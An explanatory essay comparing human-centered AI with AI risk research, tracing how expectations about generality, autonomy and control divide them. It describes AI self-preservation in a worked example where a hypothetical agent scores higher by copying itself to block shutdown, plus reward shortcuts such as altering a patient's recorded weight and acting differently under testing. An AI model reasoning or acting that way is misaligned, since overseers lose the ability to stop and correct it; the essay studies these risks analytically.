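# Expectations about AI capability and the divide between human-centered AI and AI risk research

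## The two fields and the claim that expectations divide them

Human-centered AI is research and design aimed at artificial intelligence (AI) that strengthens human abilities and stays under human control. AI risk research is the study of how advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, above all through loss of human control, and how to prevent it. People in both fields value human control over machines, but the two groups ask different questions and use different methods. One explanation is that they have different expectations about the future of AI. Many human-centered designers picture useful but limited systems, while many risk researchers picture general systems that act on their own and outperform people.

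### What each field studies

Human-centered AI grew out of human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, compares the present with the 1980s, when engineers built computers mainly for experts and a design movement arose to adapt them for everyone else. Xu quotes one definition of human-centered AI as systems that developers design and evaluate with users, and that help specified users reach specified goals in their context of use. The context of use is the users, tasks, equipment and surroundings for which a system is designed.

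A typical question in human-centered AI is how a diagnostic program should present its reasons so that a doctor accepts its good suggestions and rejects its bad ones. In *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Angelique Taylor, who designs robots for hospitals, writes that the field first asks how useful and interpretable a system is for its users, and only later what the system can do. Taylor was reviewing a book by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) lays out his framework, which calls for high automation and high human control at once. For Xu, success means better human performance, dignity and trust as well as technical quality. A team can measure much of this by watching people work with and without a system.

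AI risk research also has old roots. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of computing, worried about machines escaping control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by an international group of experts, is the current reference work. It defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems that are able to undermine control, tend to use that ability, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity.

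A typical question in AI risk research is how people can supervise a system whose work they can no longer check. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) propose using AI to help with the checking in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a research plan from Google DeepMind. As a second line of defense, they would treat the system as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring. Success in this field means that a catastrophe does not happen, which nobody can observe directly. Shah and colleagues therefore work toward a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

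The two fields describe nearly the same thing, one as human control and the other as its loss. Xu's principle of human controllability requires that people can direct, oversee and override an AI system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Researchers on human-computer interaction also discuss the danger. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by US state committees with a sample of papers from that field and related ones. In the sample, 48 percent of the papers mention AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human ones, while none of the committee reports gives the subject attention. The papers came from a repository of work on AI risk, so the share in the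 field at large is probably lower.

### The claim and the five expectations

The claim examined here is that the two fields differ less in their values than in what they expect AI to become. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) gave an early version in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, writing that much of the disagreement over advanced AI seems to be about whether large advances are possible any time soon. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) write in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the probability people assign to uncontrollable AI is arguably one of the root differences. Both works are about the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety. Human-centered AI overlaps with AI ethics but comes from design, so extending the claim to it requires separate evidence.

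"What AI will become" covers at least five separate expectations.

*Generality* is how wide a range of work a single system can do. On this account, human-centered AI assumes systems that serve particular users and goals. Shah and colleagues plan for a system that matches or exceeds 99 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

*Unattended action* is how long a system works without anyone directing it. Human-centered AI researchers picture a tool that has no goals of its own and acts only as its user directs, or at most a partner whose human colleague stays in charge. AI risk researchers picture an agent that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction.

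On *performance beyond people*, Xu cites scholars who think machines will never fully reproduce higher-order human thinking. He also expects that AI alone will not handle many complex or unfamiliar situations "in the foreseeable future". Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to AI surpassing the human level, and find it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030.

*Knowable contexts of use* concerns whether designers can tell in advance who will use a system, where and for what. Designing with users assumes that they largely can, because a team can interview the nurses who will use a system only if it knows which ward the system is for. Risk researchers mostly have in mind general-purpose systems, which other people adapt to new work after release, so they test what a system can do regardless of its intended use.

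The last is *continued human control*, or whether people can still direct, correct and stop AI as it improves. Human-centered writers assume that good design can keep people in charge. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as systems become more capable than their supervisors, and a long-standing argument that goal-directed systems tend to resist correction gives another reason for concern.

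Human-centered writers often state this fifth expectation as a demand. Xu writes in one sentence that AI cannot replace people in many applications and that people must keep the final decision. The second claim is about what people ought to do rather than what AI can do, so a person can insist on it while doubting that companies will comply. Human-centered writers also do not all hold the modest view of AI. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, accepts that AI is moving from tool toward collaborator, and lists the possible loss of ultimate human control over autonomous systems among the problems to solve.

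### What would make an expectation a crux

On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Bensinger, Arnold and gjm define a crux for a belief as a second belief such that a person who changed their mind about it would also change their mind a lot about the first. A crux between two parties is a belief that would bring their conclusions much closer if both came to share it.

Risk researchers may well expect more of AI than human-centered designers do, but that correlation would not establish that expectations divide the two fields. The same pattern would appear if people first joined a community and then adopted its forecasts along with its priorities. Better evidence would be that people who revise their expectations also revise their research priorities.

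Conditional questions are another way to test whether expectations divide the two fields. Suppose one group puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent and the other puts it at 2 percent. An interviewer then asks both to assume that general, unattended agents will exist by 2035. If they answer 25 and 21 percent, the gap has shrunk from 18 points to 4, and different expectations about such agents accounted for most of the original gap. If they answer 30 and 3 percent, the first group's estimate is still ten times the second's, so those expectations do not explain the disagreement.

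An expectation about AI capability may rest on a deeper belief. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, distinguish root disagreements, which don't depend on other disagreements, from derivative ones, which would disappear if the parties settled the root. Someone who believes that real intelligence requires a body will expect less from language models, and an argument about when AI will reach a given capability will not address that belief.

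According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), 95.4 percent of the AI ethics and AI safety papers in its sample do not engage with the divide between the two fields at all, and only 163 do.

### Rival explanations

Koçak and colleagues sort the premises of an argument into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgments. The five expectations are mainly forecasts, while the rival explanations emphasize other kinds of premises.

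Bristow and colleagues find that work on AI alignment expresses mainly utilitarian values that count future generations, while work on AI ethics gives priority to those who bear the heaviest burdens now. They find that this difference holds whatever probability people assign to catastrophe. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that someone who wants to help the worst off first will probably study fairness whatever they think about extreme risks.

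A survey gives some evidence against a deep split. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers gave similar risk ratings to four scenarios, including human extinction. This is also some evidence against the claim that expectations divide the fields, because the ratings combined likelihood with severity, so groups with different forecasts should have given different ratings. However, Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI, whose attendees may be more alike than the fields they come from.

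Two people can forecast the same system and disagree about what follows because they hold different beliefs about cause and effect. Bengio and colleagues describe experts who think catastrophe is implausible because monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) raises the belief that future AI will differ so much from today's that present research will not apply to it. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on an early date. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom as more about the importance and feasibility of working on the problem today than about timing.

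Beliefs about monitoring are hard to separate from expectations about continued human control, because a belief about monitoring is a reason for a forecast about control. If every such belief counted as an expectation, the claim that expectations divide the two fields would be nearly impossible to refute and of little value.

The two fields differ over which harms deserve attention now. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sets out the "distraction argument" that a focus on improbable extreme risks draws talent, money and attention away from harms that marginalized communities already suffer. People with the same values and forecasts can still disagree about this if only one of them believes that the two kinds of work compete for the same money. Bristow and colleagues, however, trace much of the quarrel over resources to the disagreement about how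 likely uncontrollable AI is, which would mean that the quarrel is not a separate disagreement.

*Different standards of evidence.* In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence rather than a probability. None of the studies scored high on whether its findings would hold in real deployment. A researcher who requires evidence from real deployment could set the concern aside for that reason. Uuk and colleagues do not, because responsible experimenters may never be able to stage the most dangerous behaviors realistically. They also argue against holding every kind of risk to the same threshold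 of evidence.

Researchers' training shapes their standards of evidence. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, sociotechnical researchers considering serious present-day scenarios rated methods that involve people, such as trying out a safeguard with users, 0.74 points more useful than methods that do not, such as automated benchmarks. Technical researchers' preference was 0.32 points smaller. The preference was also 0.33 points smaller for future scenarios. Expectations and standards of evidence are therefore partly linked, because researchers cannot recruit users for a system that does not exist yet.

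### Two plans for a hospital medication system

Hanna and Luis have three years and equal budgets to make a hospital's new medication system safe. Both want as few patients as possible to receive the wrong drug or dose, and neither values future patients more than present ones.

Hanna expects a bounded adviser that will read a patient's record and suggest a dose, leaving the decision to a doctor. She knows her users and their ward, so she begins with interviews and observation. She worries most about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment with 2,784 participants who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Hanna therefore plants wrong doses among the suggestions and compares two screens, one that explains the suggestion and one that asks the doctor to enter a dose first. Her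 study succeeds if doctors catch more of the planted errors and still prescribe well on days when the system is down.

Luis expects a general agent to replace the adviser within the three years, placing orders, messaging the pharmacy and rescheduling blood tests through the night, with nobody reading each order. He starts from the deployment features that Bengio and colleagues single out: how critical the surrounding processes are, what the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. Then he looks for shortcuts the agent could take. For example, if its score depends on clearing dose warnings, it could clear one by changing the patient's recorded weight. He checks whether the agent behaves differently when it has signs that it is being tested, and he builds a shutdown mechanism that does not depend on any account the agent can use. He uses this work to write a safety case for the hospital's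 board.

Both plans include an override. Hanna measures whether a tired nurse can find it in time, and Luis measures whether it still stops orders that the agent has already passed to other software. If Hanna's expectation is right, Luis has spent three years guarding against orders that no software is allowed to place, while doctors go on accepting bad suggestions. If Luis is right, nobody looks at the screen that Hanna has perfected. A mediocre agent with broad permissions and no one watching is enough to justify Luis's plan, which does not depend on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual work. The two researchers can therefore be divided by their expectations about how general AI will be and whether it will act unattended, even if they agree about whether it will outperform people.

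Suppose the hospital signs a contract for the agent, and Hanna learns of it. If she changes her plan to resemble Luis's, the expectation was a crux. She might instead keep her plan because bad suggestions are hurting patients this month and she thinks that harm should come first. She might trust the pharmacists' double checks to stop a wrong order whoever placed it, which is a belief about cause and effect. Or she might refuse to plan around laboratory tests with invented patients until someone shows her the same behavior on a ward.

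## What human-centered AI writers assume about systems and their uses

Writers on human-centered AI show what they expect of AI through the examples they choose, the designs they warn against and the methods they recommend. They rarely publish forecasts with dates and probabilities. Some of their expectations go back to an argument about software agents in the early years of the web.

### The 1997 debates

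Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated twice in early 1997 whether software should act on a user's behalf. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his name for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect within about a tenth of a second and can reverse it. He showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders that plotted their ages against the days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. His team suspected a bug when they saw unexpected lines on the chart, but they clicked on the points and found groups of young people whom the police had arrested together in drug raids. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything people notice in such a chart.

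Maes describes a software agent as one that knows its user's habits, takes initiative and keeps running while the user does other things. Her laboratory had built a marketplace called Kasbah, where a user could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and sell it within two months. The agent then negotiated with buyers or their agents. Maes thought people would have to delegate tasks to agents because the web was too large and disorderly to display, most of its users had little training, and people had more and more to keep track of.

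Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title suggests. Maes said agents complement direct manipulation and held that users must never feel out of control. Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms like those that adjust a car engine, as long as what the user sees stays predictable. Maes attributed much of their remaining disagreement to the different problems they worked on. She said his users were trained professionals with well-organized data, while hers were untrained and dealt with information that changed constantly. She also kept to tasks where a mistake does little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing.

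Neither of them relied on a forecast of powerful machines. They disagreed about whether designers can specify users and tasks in advance. Shneiderman also objected that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents weakens people's responsibility for what their computers do, and this objection does not depend on how capable the systems are.

Maes still believed in agents in 2025. In an interview for the WIRED article *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, she was optimistic about personal automation but called engineers "extremely naive" about how people and agents interact. She said that agents were still easy to trick and that users trusted them when they shouldn't. In the Masters of Scale podcast episode *What humans get (and don’t get) from AI*, she asked why anyone should aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human thinking, instead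 of AI that helps people become better versions of themselves. She therefore shares Shneiderman's aim but expects people to delegate far more to agents than he wants.

UIST, a conference on user interfaces, scheduled a new debate between the two for November 2026. The organizers wrote in the announcement that neither side had "won". Touch screens and dashboards still use direct manipulation, and Maes's agents are now used under other names, such as recommender systems and copilots.

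### Two axes instead of one scale

Shneiderman set out his later position in his 2020 framework. Designers had long used a ten-level scale, published by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978, that runs from human control to computer autonomy. Shneiderman admits that he repeated it in his own textbook writing. On such a scale, more automation always means less human control. The car industry's six levels of autonomy for self-driving cars have the same form.

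He instead treats automation and human control as two separate axes, which gives four combinations. He illustrates them with pumps that deliver painkillers to hospital patients.

| Human control | Automation | Typical cases | Pain pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | A drip delivers a fixed dose at regular times |
| Low | High | Airbags, pacemakers | A machine chooses doses from the time of day and body sensors, which do not measure how much pain the patient feels |
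| High | Low | Bicycles, pianos | The patient squeezes a trigger, and a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes and a total limit prevent an overdose |
| High | High | Elevators, phone cameras | The patient squeezes a trigger, software adjusts the dose to the patient and the disease, and staff monitor hundreds of pumps from a control center |

Shneiderman wants most complex systems in the last row, but some belong elsewhere. An airbag has to deploy before anyone could decide to use it, and a pianist wants to play without automated help. He also warns against extremes of automation and of human control. The designers of an automatic flight-control system on Boeing's 737 MAX believed it could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and the pilots had no training in overriding it. Too much human control can also be deadly, so he favors devices such as a breath test that stops a drunk driver from starting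 a car.

The choice between the rows depends on how well designers understand the task. Shneiderman would leave predictable tasks in standard surroundings largely to the machine, such as running elevators, whose shafts are much alike. For complex tasks in varied contexts, he wants both high human control and high automation. *Human-controllable AI*, a framework from 2025, uses the same two axes and marks high autonomy with low control as the danger zone. Its example is a trading algorithm that could disrupt a market before any trader can react, which makes the traders' authority over it meaningless.

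Shneiderman offers designers the metaphors of supertools, active appliances, tele-bots and control centers in place of teammates and collaborators. Shneiderman's lecture slides give examples of each. Supertools, such as digital cameras, navigation choices and search autocompletion, amplify their users' abilities. Active appliances, such as dishwashers and pacemakers, do a set job by themselves. Surgical robots are tele-bots, which a person steers from a distance, and a hospital's monitoring room is a control center.

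A phone camera shows how one device can rank high on both axes. Software sets the aperture, focuses and compensates for shaking hands. The user previews the picture, moves or zooms, and decides when to press the button. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the friend behind it, the user can correct the mistake by touching the friend's face on the screen.

Shneiderman had an example of the opposite from one of the 1997 debates. A colleague photographed the event with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, not knowing that it focused on whatever was at the center of the frame. Almost all the pictures were unusable, and nobody knew until Shneiderman went through the slides. That camera also focused automatically, but gave its user no sign that anything was wrong. In this framework, control comes largely from seeing a result before committing to it and being able to correct it easily.

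### What happens when nobody is watching

Suppose a wedding photographer gives an agent 3,000 pictures one evening and asks it to choose the best, retouch them, lay out an album and order prints by morning. Automation is very high. The photographer is asleep, so she sees no preview, and she may be unable to cancel the prints.

If the agent takes 1,000 actions and she spends 30 seconds checking each one, the review takes more than eight hours, and she gains little by delegating the album. If she checks at 20 points instead, the review takes ten minutes, but each check has to cover 50 actions. Because her attention is limited, the two axes are linked again for this job, and more unattended work means less control over the individual steps, as on the scale from 1978.

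Running unattended for a long time doesn't by itself take control away from the user. A dishwasher runs unattended, and a Kasbah agent could have two months to sell a CD. Users of both stayed in control because each system could do only a few things, all of which the users had accepted beforehand. The photographer can set similar limits by forbidding the agent to delete anything, capping the print budget and requiring her approval before any picture goes to the couple. She then controls the goal and the limits, but not the steps.

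Shneiderman's control centers and audit trails suit this kind of supervision, but his single axis of human control does not distinguish control over a system's steps from control over its limits or the ability to stop it. He calls for objective measures of control and autonomy, which he says still have to be developed. He also leaves open how people can stay vigilant when they rarely have to act and keep the skills they will need when automation fails.

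Limits on an AI system help only if the user thinks to set them. According to UX Tigers, the website of the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen, companies now use groups of agents for work that lasts several days, such as moving old software to new systems. The models still drift, miss constraints that nobody stated and sometimes turn small errors into large ones. For example, a photographer using AI to choose pictures for a wedding album may not think to mention that the bride's grandfather has died since the wedding and must be included, even if he is blurred in every picture.

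### Why the methods need a known context

Measurements depend on a known context of use as much as interviews do. In 1997 Shneiderman wanted designers to specify the users and their tasks first. They could then predict how long a given user would take to learn a task, how fast that user would work, how many errors the user would make and how much the user would remember later. These measures make sense only for a known user and task, because learning time depends on what the learner already knows and an error is a departure from what the task requires.

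A context can change even when a system has a narrow purpose. Starting in 2008, Google Flu Trends used searches for terms like tissues and flu medicine to predict flu outbreaks, so that health officials could send resources where they were needed. The predictions worked for a while, but then people began to search differently and Google changed its search algorithms. The predictions became so poor that Google closed the project. Shneiderman blames programmers for failing to anticipate these changes and recommends continuously reviewing data as contexts shift.

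The developer of a general-purpose assistant has no single context to study. A nurse may use the assistant to check a dose, and a landlord may use it to write an eviction notice. No sample of users or tasks can represent everything people will ask for.

One response is to move the research to the organization that adopts the assistant. A hospital knows its nurses and their work, so it can run the interviews and trials that the developer could not. But by then the developer has made many of the decisions that shape how the assistant behaves, and the hospital can only test the results.

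In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, a message to his mailing list, Shneiderman (2026) notes that most users don't know about ChatGPT's 25 built-in styles. He proposes a different interface that adds a panel of visible goals, styles, tones and formats to the text box, because people recognize an option more easily than they recall one. The panel can be designed without knowing the user's task in advance, but the control it gives users is over a request and its revisions, so it would help less when an assistant works alone for six hours after the request.

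Maes's answer is to measure what happens to people instead of how well they perform a task. On Masters of Scale, she describes a month-long study with OpenAI in which about a thousand people used different versions of a chatbot. Those who used it most tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. This does not show that heavy use causes loneliness, since lonely people may also use chatbots more. But researchers can measure loneliness regardless of what people use the chatbot for.

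Her software agents of the 1990s offered another solution, in which the system learns the context from its user. Designers then do not need to know every task beforehand, but they cannot check in advance what the system will learn. Human-centered researchers can therefore continue their work without a known context of use, but they lose much of their ability to find problems before release.

### Whether "tool" is a forecast, a claim or a rule

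In his essay *Human-Centered AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman predicts that future technologies are "more likely" to be supertools and active appliances than teammates. He also claims that machines lack curiosity and common sense and can fail in novel situations, and he tells designers to keep people in control and make computers predictable.

Like Xu, he sometimes combines a factual claim with a demand. For example, he urges readers to reject the idea that autonomous machines can exceed or replace human intelligence, creativity and responsibility in any meaningful sense.

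The forecast is hard to judge because it has no date and compares vague categories. Supertools have not disappeared, but *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports that thousands of start-ups and large companies advertised agents in 2025. Advertisements are weak evidence of use, but agents now work for days inside companies, which is better evidence. A designer who ignored agents because of the forecast would have prepared for the wrong products.

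The claim about machines concerns both abilities and intentions. Researchers can test how a system handles novel situations, and a later system may do better. A higher test score would not settle whether a machine has intentions of its own.

In March 2026, Shneiderman wrote to Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information, that people have goals and intentions, while any computing machine "is just a tool (or a supertool)". He blamed the term "agent" for many misconceptions because it makes computers seem human.

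Shah agreed about what machines are but thought the phrase "just a tool" may understate the practical stakes. He replied that AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what their users believe they know, affect their motivation to learn, and obscure who is accountable, precisely because people deploy them as if they had agency. He thought "supertool" captured the difference well.

If every computing machine is a tool, then so is an agent that works all night, and readers can no longer infer from the word how a system will behave or how long it will run unattended. This broad sense also conflicts with the narrower one, in which a tool acts only as its user directs.

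Shah was writing about learning and accountability, but his reply also applies to AI risk. A system without intentions could still have the ability, tendency and opportunity to undermine human control. A risk researcher could therefore accept everything Shneiderman says about intentions without changing their research plan.

Progress in AI could disprove other parts of Shneiderman's position but not the rule, because it concerns what people should build. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) similarly argue that developers can steer AI toward augmenting workers, a view they trace to human-computer interaction. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have also argued that AI is a tool people can keep under control.

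Better AI can still make the rule more expensive to follow. If an unattended agent finishes in one night what a supervised one finishes in a week, a company that insists on supervision pays for the extra time. Better AI can also remove one of the reasons for the rule. Shneiderman argues that combining high control with high automation improves performance, but that would be false for any task where human intervention makes the result worse. His argument from responsibility would still hold, because someone has to answer for the wrong prints.

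The rule also assumes that people can exercise control. If no design could keep a system controllable, a designer following the rule would have to refuse to build it. Some AI risk researchers reach the same conclusion from a forecast.

### Writers who expect more of AI

Many writers on human-centered AI do not think of AI as a tool in the narrow sense. *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence* (Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues, 2021) defines a human-centered system as an agent that pursues goals and acts on an environment that includes people. Under this definition, the agent's goals must not conflict with those of the people present, and it must never be fully autonomous.

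They turn the right to intervene into an engineering requirement. The agent's observations must include some that detect when a person wants to interrupt it. In their notation, the observation at time *t* follows a probability distribution that depends on the states of the environment and the agent:

Obs_t ~ Pr(· | State(Env)_t, State(Ag)_t)

An agent could miss or misread a request to stop, because the request reaches it as one more signal about the world. It could also detect the request correctly and carry on. Such an agent would not be human-centered under Serafini and colleagues' definition, but the definition does not ensure that an agent will comply. Risk researchers study the same problem when they investigate whether goal-directed systems resist correction.

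Xu expects AI systems to gradually gain the ability to act on their own initiative and adapt to unanticipated situations. In a 2025 comparison of AI with earlier software, he describes AI's behavior as unpredictable. Shneiderman relies on predictability to keep users in control, so Xu instead relies on his rule that people keep the final decision. He calls the goal "human-controllable autonomy". Xu takes seriously Shneiderman's worry that describing AI as a teammate could lead to a loss of control, but he keeps the metaphor.

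A dispute in October 2026 shows that researchers can resist a focus on powerful AI without doubting that it will come. Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind gave the keynote at CSCW, a conference on how people work together through computers. She suggested that researchers study several new problems, including work in which an AI directs people to do physical tasks. Prochaska (2026), in *Industrial Illusions*, thought the topics might be worth studying but objected to the implication that scholars who don't follow the agenda of large AI companies will become irrelevant. His objection doesn't depend on how capable he expects AI to become.

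Nielsen, one of the founders of usability research, expects more from AI than many AI risk researchers do. In *UX Roundup*, Nielsen (2026) predicts superintelligence around 2030. He used to think that human judgment would keep its value, but now expects AI to have better judgment within a few years. He still expects people to remain in control. He argues that evolution gave animals drives to dominate and reproduce, but engineers design AI without such drives, so it will do what people tell it. He expects people to keep deciding what AI should do and to keep persuading one another in person.

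Nielsen agrees with risk researchers about how well AI systems will perform but not about whether people will be able to control them. His disagreement depends on whether a system that did not evolve could still come to resist people. He supports his answer with an analogy to lion tamers, who control animals much stronger than themselves, but offers no experiments. The argument that goal-directed systems resist correction does not require evolved drives. An agent that has to deliver an album by morning will fail if someone shuts it down, so its task already gives it a reason to avoid being stopped.

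Under Nielsen's division of labor, a manager chooses among an AI's proposals and can overrule the AI. If AI has better judgment than people do, however, she will have to rely on its assessment of which proposal is best, and she would have little basis for knowing when to overrule it.

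## The case for expecting powerful agents, and the reply that AI is a normal technology

The manager who cannot tell when to overrule her AI has reached the last step of a longer argument, which AI risk researchers have made in various forms since the 2000s. It has four premises:

1. AI systems will become more general, until a single system can do a wide range of work.
2. Users and companies gain by letting such systems act on their own, so they will let them.
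3. A system pursuing almost any goal has reason to keep its resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Once such a system is capable enough, people may fail when they try to correct or stop it.

If all four hold, people could lose control of systems they deliberately built and deployed, even if those systems aren't hostile. Anyone can check the forecasts about generality and delegation against the products on sale. The claims about shutdown and correction are harder to test, because a system might accept correction for years and resist only once it is able to.

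### Why a system might avoid shutdown

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would adopt some of the same subgoals, such as gaining resources and protecting themselves. Nick Bostrom later named this idea instrumental convergence.

Suppose the wedding photographer's agent chooses the plan with the highest expected score. It gets 100 points if it finishes the album and 0 if she switches it off first, and it estimates a 20 percent chance that she will. It could remove that risk by copying itself to a computer she does not know about, but the time this takes would reduce its score by 5 points.

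- Leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 points
- Block the switch: 100 − 5 = 95 points

The agent does better by blocking the shutdown. This is true whenever *p* × *V* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of a shutdown, *V* is the value of finishing and *c* is what the agent loses by blocking. The same condition applies whether the goal involves albums, paperclips or curing patients, which is why the premise says "almost any goal".

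Longer jobs strengthen the incentive to block. If the photographer has a 1 percent chance of switching the agent off in any hour, blocking is worth 5 points on a six-hour job but not on a five-hour one.

The calculation applies only to a system that plans toward a score, knows about the switch and has some way to block it. A chess program plans toward a score but knows nothing of its plug. Designers can also change what the agent expects from a shutdown:

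| What the agent believes about a shutdown | Leaves the switch alone | Blocks the switch |
|---|---|---|
| It earns 0 points | 80 | 95 |
| It earns 100 points, the same as finishing | 100 | 95 |
| It earns 0 points, but the photographer would use the switch only if the album were going to do 200 points' worth of harm | 80 | 35 |

Giving the agent equal points for a shutdown removes its reason to resist, but the designers have to set the number correctly. If a shutdown earned 130 points, the agent would do best by getting itself switched off at once. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analyzed the idea behind the last row, which is that an agent unsure what people want can treat their use of the switch as information about it. This protection weakens if the agent becomes sure it knows what the photographer wants, or decides that she often presses the switch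 by mistake.

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In many simple environments, the best way to pursue most goals is to keep options open, which means avoiding shutdown because it removes them all. The theorem concerns perfectly optimal behavior. Training gives a language model a mixture of habits, and the theorem doesn't show how closely those habits resemble the pursuit of a single score.

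### Whether AI could remain a tool

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned whether advanced AI had to be an agent. He did so in a critique of the Singularity Institute, then the best-known organization working on AI risk. He described an agent as a system that calculates which action would best serve a goal and then carries it out. A "tool AI" makes the same calculation but displays the result, along with alternatives and their likely consequences. His example was Google Maps, which finds a route but does not steer the car. He thought even very powerful AI could work this way, with far less danger.

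The independent writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would turn the tools into agents. He argued that a tool that waits for approval is slower and more expensive than an agent that doesn't, so companies that use agents will outcompete those that use tools. He also expected agents to be more intelligent. Choosing which data to collect, which experiment to run or how long to think about a problem is an action, and a system that learns to choose well will learn faster than one that doesn't make these choices.

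Recent developments support Gwern's economic argument. The photographer who would have to check 1,000 actions has a reason to delegate, and companies now sell agents to people like her. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering, also fit his point about intelligence. But designers can still choose to build what Karnofsky calls a tool instead of an agent. For example, a hospital can buy software that proposes doses and not let it place orders.

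K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, doubted that general ability requires a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described many specialized services, each with a limited task and budget. One might design proteins, another might test the designs, and others might develop new services on request. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including AI research, but none would have broad, long-term goals. Part of this picture now looks dated because a single language model can translate, write programs and search case law. But companies often run such a model as many separate copies with narrow roles, and Drexler's idea then becomes advice about how much each copy should be allowed to do and remember.

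Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, is among the best-known scientists to warn of losing control of AI, but he does not consider agents inevitable. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that show its uncertainty. The system could help people do research. It could also guard other systems by estimating the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high.

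Someone could still make a Scientist AI part of an agent by asking it which action would best achieve a goal and connecting it to software that carries out the answer. The proposal therefore needs rules about who may run the system and what they may connect to it. A risk researcher who supports the proposal agrees that powerful agents are dangerous but rejects the forecast that companies have to build them.

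### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to grow more capable indefinitely but think people can stay in control. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. Neither of them comes from human-computer interaction, but their forecast is the fullest from the view of AI as a tool, with causes and a timescale that Shneiderman's prediction lacks. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over decades. They intend "AI as normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation. They call the prediction their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

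Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing methods (such as language models), developing applications, and spreading those applications through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden improvement in methods does not suddenly change society. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

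One reason for this caution is that complex models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

The main historical example behind the view that AI is a normal technology is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came some 40 years after the first power stations, when owners rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. A weakness of the comparison is that AI may help companies reorganize around it, which electric motors could not do.

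Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that it matters more than intelligence. Modern people have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of better knowledge and tools. They see AI as another such tool, so they think the right comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people with simple software at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

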